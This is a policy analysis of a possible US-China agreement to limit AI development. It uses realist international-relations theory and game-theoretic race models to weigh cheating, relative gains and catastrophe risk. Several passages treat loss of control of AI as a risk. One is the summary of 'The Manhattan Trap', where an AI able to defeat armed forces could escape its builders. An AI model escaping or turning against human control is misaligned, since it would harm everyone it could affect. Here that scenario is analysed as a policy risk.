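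### If Beijing says no

A supporter of a mutual deal still has to say what happens if China refuses. Nora Belrose raised a version of this question in an older debate about her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. When some advocates described a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation arrived, she replied that this label didn't mean a global pause would follow. She asked whether the stop-gap would be worse than no pause at all if a global one never came.

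Advocates answer her question differently. Alexander wrote in March that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, but by November he was arguing against people who did. He called their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, includes the view that a country alarmed about AI should restrict it even if it expects others to keep racing. Alexander thought a consensus for SURA had formed among the people around him. Mowshowitz denies this and says the full version is rare. So "almost nobody" was probably too strong, though it still fairly describes the advocates Alexander had quoted.

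Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety (quoted in Pace, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026). His fallback is for those companies to build powerful AI as early as they can, then use whatever lead they have to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to racing. If Buterin is right, that is a serious criticism of Alexander, but it also means Alexander isn't proposing unilateral disarmament, since he would race if the talks failed.

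### When a mutual deal turns into a unilateral one

Critics can restate their charge without misreading the proposal. If both countries sign and China secretly keeps training, the United States is in a unilateral pause without knowing it.

How much it matters depends on three outcomes. Let M be the value to the United States of a limit that both countries keep, R the value of having no limit, and U the value of keeping the limit while China secretly breaks it. Let p be the probability that China cheats and nobody finds out in time. (If Washington does find out in time, assume that it resumes work and ends up roughly at R.) Leaving that case aside, signing is better than not signing when

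(1 − p)M + pU > R,

which is the same as

p < (M − R) / (M − U).

If M is 10, R is 4 and U is 0, the deal is worth signing as long as p is below 60 per cent. If a secret Chinese breakthrough would be a catastrophe, so that U is −50, p has to be below 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why two people with the same opinion of China's honesty can disagree about a deal. The strength of the charge depends on how likely undetected cheating is and how much harm it would do. That harm depends in turn on how far a cheater could get before the other side responded.

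The probability p is the chance that China tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that monitors miss it. If China had an even chance of trying and monitors missed one violation in five, p would be 10 per cent. Better monitoring lowers both chances, since a government that expects to be caught has less reason to try. So neither a record of past Chinese violations nor a way to hide chips is enough to establish the charge.

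Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the AI security firm Gladstone AI, thinks the risk of missing a violation is too high at present. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview, he says nobody yet has the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped. He also considers a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. But he and his brother Edouard expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into a deal anyway, and they want the United States to prepare the tools to enforce it. They think engineers can reduce the chance of undetected cheating.

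Both governments might cheat. One of Alexander's readers suspected that American military or intelligence agencies would, and others imagined the two sides deliberately negotiating weak inspections. The result would be a secret race. Some readers thought this race would at least be slower without commercial profits to drive it. Others replied that safety researchers would have only old public models to work with while governments built new ones in secret. This is a danger of a badly monitored mutual deal, but it isn't unilateral disarmament.

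Under the formula, if a critic values M below R, no level of verification will make the deal worth signing for them, so the risk of cheating doesn't affect their decision. The Free Beacon's editors seem to think this way, since they object to losing the American edge whether or not China complies. Their objection applies in full to a mutual agreement, as do the fears that a deal would favour authoritarian states or that China would use the talks to catch up.

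A concern about hardware also applies to a mutual agreement. One reader pointed out that China could comply with a ban on training while building chip factories, and so catch up with the US by the time the pause ended or collapsed. Whether this is a flaw depends on the agreement's terms. The draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would give its agency a division for safeguards on chip manufacturing, but a deal that covered only training would still allow China to build the factories.

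The objection that China would race ahead while the United States stood still does not hold against a mutual agreement. China could pull ahead this way only if it cheated and nobody caught it in time, or if the United States kept to the limit after China had openly left. If China refused to agree, the proposal would achieve nothing, but the refusal would do no harm unless the United States then stopped alone.

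### Four questions for any proposal

Readers can sort most texts on this subject, including the objections, by asking four things.

1. Whom does the limit bind? If it is only American companies, or only companies in democracies, the unilateral objection applies directly.

2. What triggers it? Supporter's pause would start at a red line that both governments had agreed in advance. OpenAI's started when OpenAI became worried.

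3. What releases it? Look for a date, a safety standard, or a right to resume work if the other side breaks the agreement. Without such a right, a mutual deal can become a unilateral one even after the cheating comes to light.

4. Who checks? An inspector with access to both countries makes undetected cheating less likely. Evaluators in San Francisco can't see what happens in Hangzhou.

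## Why might a state refuse a deal that makes both sides safer?

A critic could accept that a deal would bind both countries, and that both would keep it and be safer for it, but still advise the US president to reject it. The reasoning comes from realist scholars of international relations, who argue that governments often refuse agreements that would benefit them because a rival would benefit more. This theory underlies claim 4, that an honest deal would shift power to China.

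### States with nobody above them

Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave realism its modern form, started from anarchy, by which he meant that no authority stands above states. A company that breaks a contract can end up in court, but nobody can make a great power keep a treaty. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that even large gains for both sides won't bring two states to cooperate "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". He doesn't assume that either state is aggressive, only that each is unsure what the other will do with its new strength. The Open University quotes Waltz's passage in a course on cooperation and conflict between the United States and China.

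Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago explains that, for Waltz, states aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals because that gives them the best chance of survival. Mearsheimer himself went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that great powers seek as much power as they can get, and ideally dominance of their own region, because no state can be sure of another's intentions and the strongest state is the safest. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says the lesson for every state from China's century of weakness, when stronger powers preyed on it, is to "be as powerful as you can".

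Scholars call Waltz's view defensive realism and Mearsheimer's offensive realism. A defensive realist could advise the United States to accept a smaller lead in AI if that lead still kept the country safe. An offensive realist would regret losing any of the lead, and would expect China to regret settling for second place.

These books are not about AI, and it is mostly other writers who apply them to it. Waltz died in 2013. Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still considers great-power competition endemic. According to the summary in India's World, he expects that China will not overtake the United States by 2076, because its population is shrinking and ageing. The summary lists Taiwan and the South and East China Seas as possible flashpoints but doesn't mention AI, so we can't infer his position on an AI treaty from it. Stephen Walt of Harvard discussed his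 article *Hedging on Hegemony* on The International Security Podcast. He thinks offensive realism exaggerates China's incentive to dominate its region, and that the two countries can keep a peaceful balance of power there. Because his view is about East Asia, it would be a stretch to count it as support for limits on AI.

### Grieco's formula

Joseph Grieco turned Waltz's worry into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was arguing with liberal institutionalists, who held that states care mainly about their own gains and that international institutions can help them to cooperate. Grieco thought they had missed half of the problem. A state may fear that its partner will cheat, but it may also fear that an honest partner will gain more. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

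U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about what it gets itself.

Suppose a deal gives the United States 10 and China 14, while having no deal is worth 9 to the United States. Let k be the weight the United States puts on the gap between China's payoff and its own. If k is 0.5, the United States values the deal at 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 and refuses it, even though signing would leave it better off in absolute terms. If k is 0.2, it values the deal at 9.2 and accepts. At k = 0.25, it is indifferent between deal and no deal.

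Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in security than in trade, and higher for a state whose power is declining. He also expected it to rise when a state can easily turn gains in one field into power in another. Nearly all of these conditions apply to AI restraint between the United States and China. The two countries are long-standing rivals, many Americans believe that their country is losing ground, and a model that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for a military hacking unit.

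AI progress may also compound through recursive self-improvement. A gap that widens by 20 per cent a year is about two and a half times as large after five years, so a government would be unwise to judge the gap by its size when the deal is signed.

But AI leads don't always grow. DeepSeek closed the gap with OpenAI's first reasoning model in four months, and a gap that brief shouldn't worry anyone for long. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the two countries are following different paths to AI leadership. If he is right, one side could lead in the most capable models while the other led in putting AI to use, and W − V would no longer be a single, easily measured number.

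A weakness of the formula is that nobody can observe k directly. An analyst can explain any decision afterward by saying that k was high if the government refused a deal and low if it signed. So the formula can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do unless someone estimates k in advance. It is still useful because it shows that a critic must claim either that the gap is large or that the country should mind it a great deal.

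### Who would fall behind under a freeze?

Which country gains more depends on the terms. If both sides stopped where they were, China would remain behind the United States, and Chris McGuire doubts that Beijing would accept that gap. A common ceiling somewhat above the best American model would instead let Chinese developers catch up. Both outcomes are reasonable grounds for objection, but they would result from different treaties.

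Each government also has to compare a freeze with the future it expects without one. A Chinese official who thinks cheap electricity and a large industrial base will put China ahead by 2035 would see a freeze today as a serious loss. An American official who expects better chips to widen the US lead would also see it as a loss. They can't both be right, but both would have a reason to refuse. If they agreed about which country would gain ground without a freeze, only that country would have this reason to refuse, because the freeze would help the other.

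In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) notes that leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and that they have an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. A government negotiating over AI would want to look as though it could do very well without a deal. Even long talks may therefore fail to bring together the two sides' forecasts of what would happen without one.

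A side that clearly gains more from a deal can share the gain. In the example above, China could make a concession that shifts 1 from its own gain to the United States, so that the United States gets 11 and China gets 13. With k still at 0.5, the deal is now worth 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 10 to the United States, more than the 9 it has without a deal. China still gets much more than 9. Fearon points out that states can usually find side payments of this kind or link one issue to another.

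An AI agreement could do this by setting a lower ceiling for China, leaving American chip controls in place, or pairing an equal ceiling with Chinese trade concessions. But a trade concession helps only if it offsets the loss of security, and it is hard to say how much trade is worth a month's lead in AI. Realists are right that an uneven deal can fail, but they haven't shown that every AI deal has to be uneven.

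### Promises from a country whose power is growing

Side payments are harder to arrange when one country has to keep its part of the bargain later. Suppose China promised that if it caught up under a common ceiling, it would not use its new strength to demand more over Taiwan. A Chinese leader could mean this and still have good reason to break the promise once China was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but at least one will have an incentive to break the deal, and nobody can enforce it.

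War destroys things, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon used this idea to correct the usual argument from anarchy, which is that states fight because no world government stops them. They are equally free to make a bargain, so a realist has to explain why the bargain fails. People who reject AI limits simply because there is no world government to enforce them have to explain the same thing.

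In one of Fearon's models, two states divide some benefit every year, and if they fight, the winner decides the division from then on. One state's power is about to grow. Let p₁ be its chance of winning a war this year and p₂ its higher chance from next year onwards. Let δ be how much a state values next year's benefit compared with this year's, and c what a war would cost the declining state, measured in years of the whole benefit. Even if the rising state offers everything this year, the declining state does better by attacking now when

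δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

If p₁ is 0.4, p₂ is 0.7 and δ is 0.9, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01c, so the declining state attacks unless its losses from war would exceed 23. Holding the entire benefit forever is worth only 10 on the same scale. The declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion and isn't mistaken about the rising state's intentions.

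For the United States and China, the cost of war, c, would include the cost of a possible nuclear war, which could easily be more than twice the value of whatever they were fighting over. This is a good reason to doubt that a shift in AI power would lead to an attack. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and find that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's reasoning but finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

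The disagreement depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state controlling superintelligence could end the vulnerability that now restrains both powers, so US control could permanently undermine China's security. China would then have to weigh the risk of nuclear war now against lasting insecurity later. Nobody knows whether superintelligence could do this, but the possibility alone could frighten Chinese planners.

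The commitment problem applies as much to a United States that is pulling ahead as it does to China, though Americans who worry about it usually have China's promises in mind. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could persuade other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think this would be difficult if everyone were certain that only the United States would obtain the new capabilities, though extensive policy work and technical breakthroughs together might be enough. They think it would be easier if adversaries were unsure what the United States would be able to do, which they consider the realistic case.

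Patell and Guest discuss a promise about how to *use* AI. A limit on *developing* it has the advantage of taking effect before anyone has the power that would tempt them to break a promise about use. Fearon similarly argues that rising states can have an incentive to limit the sources of their new strength so that others don't attack them. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory gave something to the others to restore the balance. So the commitment problem is also an argument for mutual restraint, though critics tend to use it only as an objection.

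The remedy works only if the limit restrains the source of power. A government can hand over chips but not its engineers' knowledge, so if China reached the limit with excellent engineers and a large chip industry, it could still leave the agreement and move ahead quickly.

Robert Powell (2006), a political scientist at Berkeley, shows that the commitment problems Fearon describes share much the same mechanism, which also appears when states bargain over something that affects their future bargaining power. One of his examples is the Munich conference of 1938, where Germany gained territory and Czechoslovakia lost the border fortifications it needed to resist the next demand. The United States could make the same mistake if it gave up part of its AI lead for a quieter relationship with China, and China then used its stronger position to ask for more.

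Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back but would prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Threatening to retaliate later doesn't help, because the victim would be dead. The United States and China would face the same problem if breaking an AI agreement could bring permanent dominance. If it brought a lead of only a few months, the injured side could resume developing AI, and the threat to do so could help deter a violation.

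Some strategists have proposed a substitute for an authority that could enforce a deal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country could attack the other's most important AI facilities, and fear of such an attack might stop either from trying for dominance. This requires no trust, which should appeal to a realist. But each government would have to notice when the other was getting close to dominance, and an attack on a data centre could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing AI controls on such threats, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

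### When can a state use its advantage?

Powell had already answered Grieco differently in 1991, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, using a simple model in which states care only about their own payoffs. If states would lose little by fighting, the one that gains more now can later use its extra strength to take what the other has. The other state therefore has to worry about the gap, even though it doesn't mind gaps in themselves. If fighting would do too much damage, neither state can use the advantage this way, and the two can cooperate even though one gains more.

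On this account, k depends on whether the gap is usable. China and the United States can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, so most differences in wealth between them are useless for conquest. That would explain how two rivals could trade for decades while one grew much faster. It also suggests that the United States could lose some of its AI lead without much danger.

AI could still be an exception. A country could use better models for cyberattacks or economic pressure without starting a war. Future systems might also make war less dangerous for the country that has them, by finding hidden submarines or disabling an enemy's launch systems. A gap in AI would then matter much more than a gap in car exports. There is little public evidence on how close either country is to such systems. Critics who say that the United States must keep its lead are making a prediction about military technology,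 and they can't use realism to determine whether it is correct.

In Powell's (1996) model, the chance of war depends on the mismatch between what each state has and what it could expect to win by force. When these are about equal, fighting gains a state too little to justify the losses. A fast AI race could create a mismatch, because power would shift while borders and alliances stayed the same. A freeze would slow that shift, whereas a common ceiling that let China catch up could cause a smaller shift. A realist who worries about war might prefer whichever arrangement changes the balance of power most slowly, even if another would give the United States more power.

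Duncan Snidal challenged Grieco's argument in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepted that concern about relative gains makes cooperation between two states harder. But he found that it matters much less if the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still when there are more than two competitors. Whether states competing over AI are in a prisoner's dilemma is a separate question.

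Suppose the United States compares itself with both China and a third power, and each gap has a weight of 0.25 in the formula. As before, the deal gives the United States 10 and China 14, while the third power gets nothing. The deal is now worth 10 − 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 11.5 to the United States, because the 2.5 it gains from getting ahead of the third power exceeds the 1 it loses from falling behind China.

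This doesn't help much with AI. Nearly all of the most advanced developers are in two countries, so the case is close to the one Snidal found hard. A restraint agreement also differs from most cooperation, because a country that stays out can benefit from the extra safety while it keeps building AI. If the third power got 16 this way, the deal would be worth only 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5 to the United States, less than having no deal. Adding a country would then make agreement harder. This is one reason the draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would deny such chips to countries that stay out.

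A project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, makes a more general version of this objection. It claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong when many states are involved and the benefit is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contribute. The objection is relevant because safety from uncontrolled AI is such a good, but the evidence offered is the researcher's own master's dissertation, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

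Grieco answered both critics in their joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for a state to care about gaps in gains. For the United States and China, the dispute with Snidal matters little, since both men accepted that cooperation is hardest when there are only two rivals. The dispute with Powell matters more, because AI could give one country leverage over the other without any fighting.

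### Realists who favour arms control

Some realists have argued that a state can protect itself by cooperating. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis distinguished four situations, based on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Defence is easier | Attack is easier |
|---|---|---|
| States can tell the weapons apart | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming others | Aggressors give warning by the weapons they buy |
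| States can't tell the weapons apart | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly secure | Most dangerous: preparing for defence looks like preparing for attack |

Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95) argues that a realist should compare the risks of an arms race with the risks of arms control. A state that races may lose, and even if it wins, it may have made its rival so insecure that the rival becomes more dangerous. Limits are also risky because the rival could cheat. Glaser concludes that limits will sometimes be the safer choice, particularly when they reduce the ability to attack more than the ability to defend.

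AI doesn't fit neatly into any of Jervis's four situations. A model very good at hacking can find flaws for an attacker to exploit or for a defender to repair, and the advantage may go to whoever gets the model first. In biology, an attacker might need only one working pathogen, while the defender needs vaccines for millions of people. In other areas, such as tracking incoming missiles, AI might help defenders more than attackers.

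A state may refuse a deal because military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon. Military uses of AI could still produce an arms race. A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), adds that AI depends on private companies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) judges overall that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI, and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications.

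Inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of training runs by checking how much computing a developer had used, without knowing what the model was for. But the limit would also stop models that are useful only to hospitals and accountants, so both countries would have to give up more. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that inspections can also endanger a state, because monitoring thorough enough to catch a cheater may expose the state's military weaknesses.

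AI, then, clearly fails one of the two conditions that make arms control attractive to realists, which is that offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. Nobody yet knows whether it meets the other, which concerns defence. Glaser's comparison could still favour a deal because in an AI race, unlike an ordinary arms race, both countries might lose control of what they build.

In Grieco's example, the United States refused a deal worth 8 because having no deal was worth 9. Suppose the race could end in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and that the deal would prevent it. If the chance of disaster is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, having no deal is worth less than 8 and the United States should sign, even with k still at 0.5 and China still gaining more. A realist who shares Trump's view that the risks are manageable would put the chance much lower and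 refuse. Two people who fully agree with Grieco about rivalry can therefore disagree about the treaty because they differ on how likely AI is to escape human control.

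## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause on AI because China wouldn't. The usual argument for racing adds that if China did pause, the United States would do even better by carrying on and winning. Together, these claims mean that racing is the right choice whatever China does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and holding back on trust in one is naive. But AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma only if governments rank the possible outcomes in one particular order, and their ranking depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is.

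### Three games with the same two moves

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint. Each country then faces four possible outcomes: it races alone, both restrain themselves, both race, or it restrains itself alone. The three games below differ only in how the countries rank these outcomes.

| Game | Ranking, from best to worst | What a sensible government does |
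|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | Races, whatever it expects the other to do |
| Stag hunt | Both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | Whatever it expects the other to do |
| Deadlock | Race alone, both race, both restrain, restrain alone | Races, and doesn't want a deal |

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the other will. In a deadlock, at least one player prefers open competition to mutual restraint, so there is no deal to make.

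Critics who call mutual restraint naive assume either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would gain by breaking an agreement that the United States kept. In a deadlock, China wouldn't want the agreement at all. In a stag hunt, though, China would have no reason to cheat if it trusted the United States to comply, so an American offer of restraint would be risky but not naive.

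We can't tell which game the two countries are in by watching them, because all three can end with both racing. A government determined to win no matter what would keep going, and so would one that would gladly stop but doesn't trust the other to stop too. Researchers sometimes choose the prisoner's dilemma by convention. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, but this classification isn't evidence of how Washington or Beijing ranks the outcomes.

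### How danger changes the game

Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on the risk of catastrophe. On a scale from 0 to 100, a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI is worth 0 to a government, losing the race 20, mutual restraint 70 and winning 100. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so a race that ends without catastrophe is worth 60 on average.

Suppose that one country racing alone has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two countries racing each other have a 20 per cent chance because both cut corners. Racing alone is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and racing together is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. A country that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0.9 × 20 = 18, since a catastrophe caused by the rival would hit it too. The second column shows the same calculations with risks of 40 and 50 per cent.

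| | 10% risk alone, 20% together | 40% risk alone, 50% together |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 90 | 60 |
| Both restrain | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 48 | 30 |
| Restrain alone | 18 | 12 |

At the lower risks, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A government does better by racing if its rival restrains itself (90 against 70) and also if its rival races (48 against 18). So both race and get 48, although both would have preferred the 70 they would get from mutual restraint.

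The higher risks turn it into a stag hunt. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth only 60, less than the 70 from joining in the restraint. But if the rival races, racing is still better than holding back, by 30 to 12. The right choice therefore depends on q, the chance that the other side restrains itself. Restraint pays if

70q + 12(1 − q) ≥ 60q + 30(1 − q),

which means that q must be at least 64 per cent. That is a lot of confidence for either of these governments to have in the other, so a stag hunt is no guarantee of success.

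The game changes when racing alone carries a 30 per cent risk, because racing alone is then worth 70, the same as mutual restraint. The threshold would be 10 per cent if mutual restraint were worth 90, and 50 per cent if it were worth 50.

The risk from racing *together* does not affect where this change occurs. If that risk rose to 50 per cent while the risk from racing alone stayed at 10, the four payoffs would be 90, 70, 30 and 18, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. If a close race would be as dangerous as advocates of restraint often say, both sides have more reason to want a deal, but each would still be tempted to break it.

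The game becomes a deadlock only if someone values mutual restraint much less. An American official might score mutual restraint at 40 if they thought it would let China catch up and strongly objected to that. At the lower risks, this official would prefer an open race, worth 48, to mutual restraint.

At the other extreme, restraint can pay even if the rival races. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent when one country races and 90 per cent when both do. Holding back while the rival races is then worth 12, and racing too is worth only 6. The physicist Max Tegmark, who calls the contest a suicide race, thinks the real situation is like this. In his view, neither government would gain from letting a company build an AI that could remove the government itself from power, so each would stop out of self-interest, even without an agreement. He thinks the two leaderships haven't yet understood this, so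 his argument doesn't predict what they will do now. It also fails for any leader who thinks engineers will keep the system under control.

### What the published models find

The illustration assumes that a close race is more dangerous than one country racing alone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a model to explain how competition could make it so. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

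Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win. For each small unit of safety it gives up, this is worth se/μ, where μ is the range of capability among teams. (When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.) The team also loses 1/n, because with n equal teams that is its chance of winning anyway, and its winning AI is now less safe. It stops cutting when the two are equal, which gives

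s = μ/(en).

With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it rises to 80 per cent. With two teams at half the maximum enmity, it falls to zero. The danger therefore depends on both the technology and how much the competitors dread each other's success.

However, the teams can choose only how carefully to race, not whether to stop together. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, considers that option. They accept the hawks' premise that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that it makes racing unattractive. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it escaped control. The AI would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control.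 And the few people in charge of it would gain power over their own country too.

They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraint alone 0, so a government should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will, compared with 64 per cent in the earlier illustration. They therefore think verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on valuing racing alone at a fifth of mutual restraint, and an official who thinks the system would probably stay under control has no reason to accept that number.

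In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the hawks' prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing together and 0 for restraint alone. They first lower the payoff for racing together to 1 because of its dangers, which doesn't change the ranking. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not achieve lasting dominance. Racing and restraint now have the same payoff when the rival shows restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

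That is true only in a strict sense. Against a rival that races, racing still gets 1 and restraint gets 0, so a government with any doubt about its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrix at this stage is exactly on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so even a small extra benefit from cooperation would make it a stag hunt. Their further arguments include the claims that racing makes the other side more likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

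Two papers from 2026 work out where such boundaries are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a front-runner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The crucial quantity is C, the cost of losing control compared with the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. If the two countries are level, the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give the following results:

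- When C is below about 1.6, both race.
- When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
- When C is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser got 0.3 instead of nothing, the first boundary would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. So how bad it is to lose the race matters about as much as how bad a catastrophe would be.

Roussel and colleagues also find that when one country is well ahead, it can pause while the laggard races. The front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it has a chance to overtake. This outcome should worry Americans. It also counts against Supporter's claim in Scott Alexander's dialogue that the country that is behind has more reason to want a pause. A laggard does want its rival to slow down, but it won't necessarily slow down too.

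In this model, one country still wins the race if both pause, so a pause is only a careful way of continuing it. The results therefore apply better to a speed limit than to a treaty meant to last for decades. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025. Their affiliation is relevant to the paper's argument that governments are moving towards the conditions for a pause, though it is no reason to doubt the algebra.

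The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two competitors change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a rate g, slower than the competitors can race, and the chance of disaster rises as the leader gets further ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety. If α is how strongly a competitor's profits grow with its own capability and β how strongly they shrink with its rival's, there are two boundaries for the risk:

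(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower boundary, the two can't sustain pacing. Between the boundaries, either racing or pacing can be stable. Above the upper boundary, pacing is stable but permanent racing by both is not. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. If the risk is 0.9 and the rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races, although slowing down would lower its payoff by only 1.5 per cent.

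Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries. If g were 0.9 in the same example, the boundaries would be at 0.1 and 0.2, because two competitors who pace themselves would advance almost as fast as two who race, and so would gain less by racing. Governments that want a deal could make one easier to keep by paying for safety research, even before they agree on anything.

In the low-risk zone, both competitors earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are in a deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of restraint can fairly cite this result. But Fudenberg and Koh model companies that seek profit, and suggest only in a footnote that their findings might apply to the United States and China. Two companies can both grow richer from better AI, but if two armed forces both improve, the gains may largely cancel out, which in the model means β is close to α. The lower boundary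 is then close to zero, so the low-risk zone, where deadlock occurs, almost disappears. Both sides could still keep racing because they fear each other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier result. It describes a "suicide region" in which rational players race even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner takes nearly the whole prize. A higher risk of catastrophe enlarges this region and does not deter them. To see how this could happen, suppose that losing in the earlier illustration scores 0, the same as catastrophe. A government whose rival is racing then scores 0 by holding back, so it should race even at a 90 per cent risk, which leaves it with 5. But if it were sure that its rival would hold back, it would still prefer the 70 from mutual restraint to racing alone at that risk. The gloomy result therefore depends on believing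 both that the other side will race and that losing to it is as bad as extinction.

### Does the winner take all?

Much therefore depends on how good it is to win and how bad it is to lose. Suppose the leader's advantage soon faded, so that winning scored 80 and losing 40. The average would still be 60, but the game in the illustration would become a stag hunt once racing alone carried a 12.5 per cent risk, instead of 30 per cent.

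DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, which is one reason to expect leads to fade. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that dominance may depend on the size of the gap rather than on reaching a particular level first. If AI progress came in numbered steps, a country at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. A country would then need a large lead to dominate, and its rival could try to prevent that through copying, theft or sabotage.

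Stealing may be the easiest of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Military strength also requires a lot of hardware. A country with an excellent model still has to build the drones, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon's view that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

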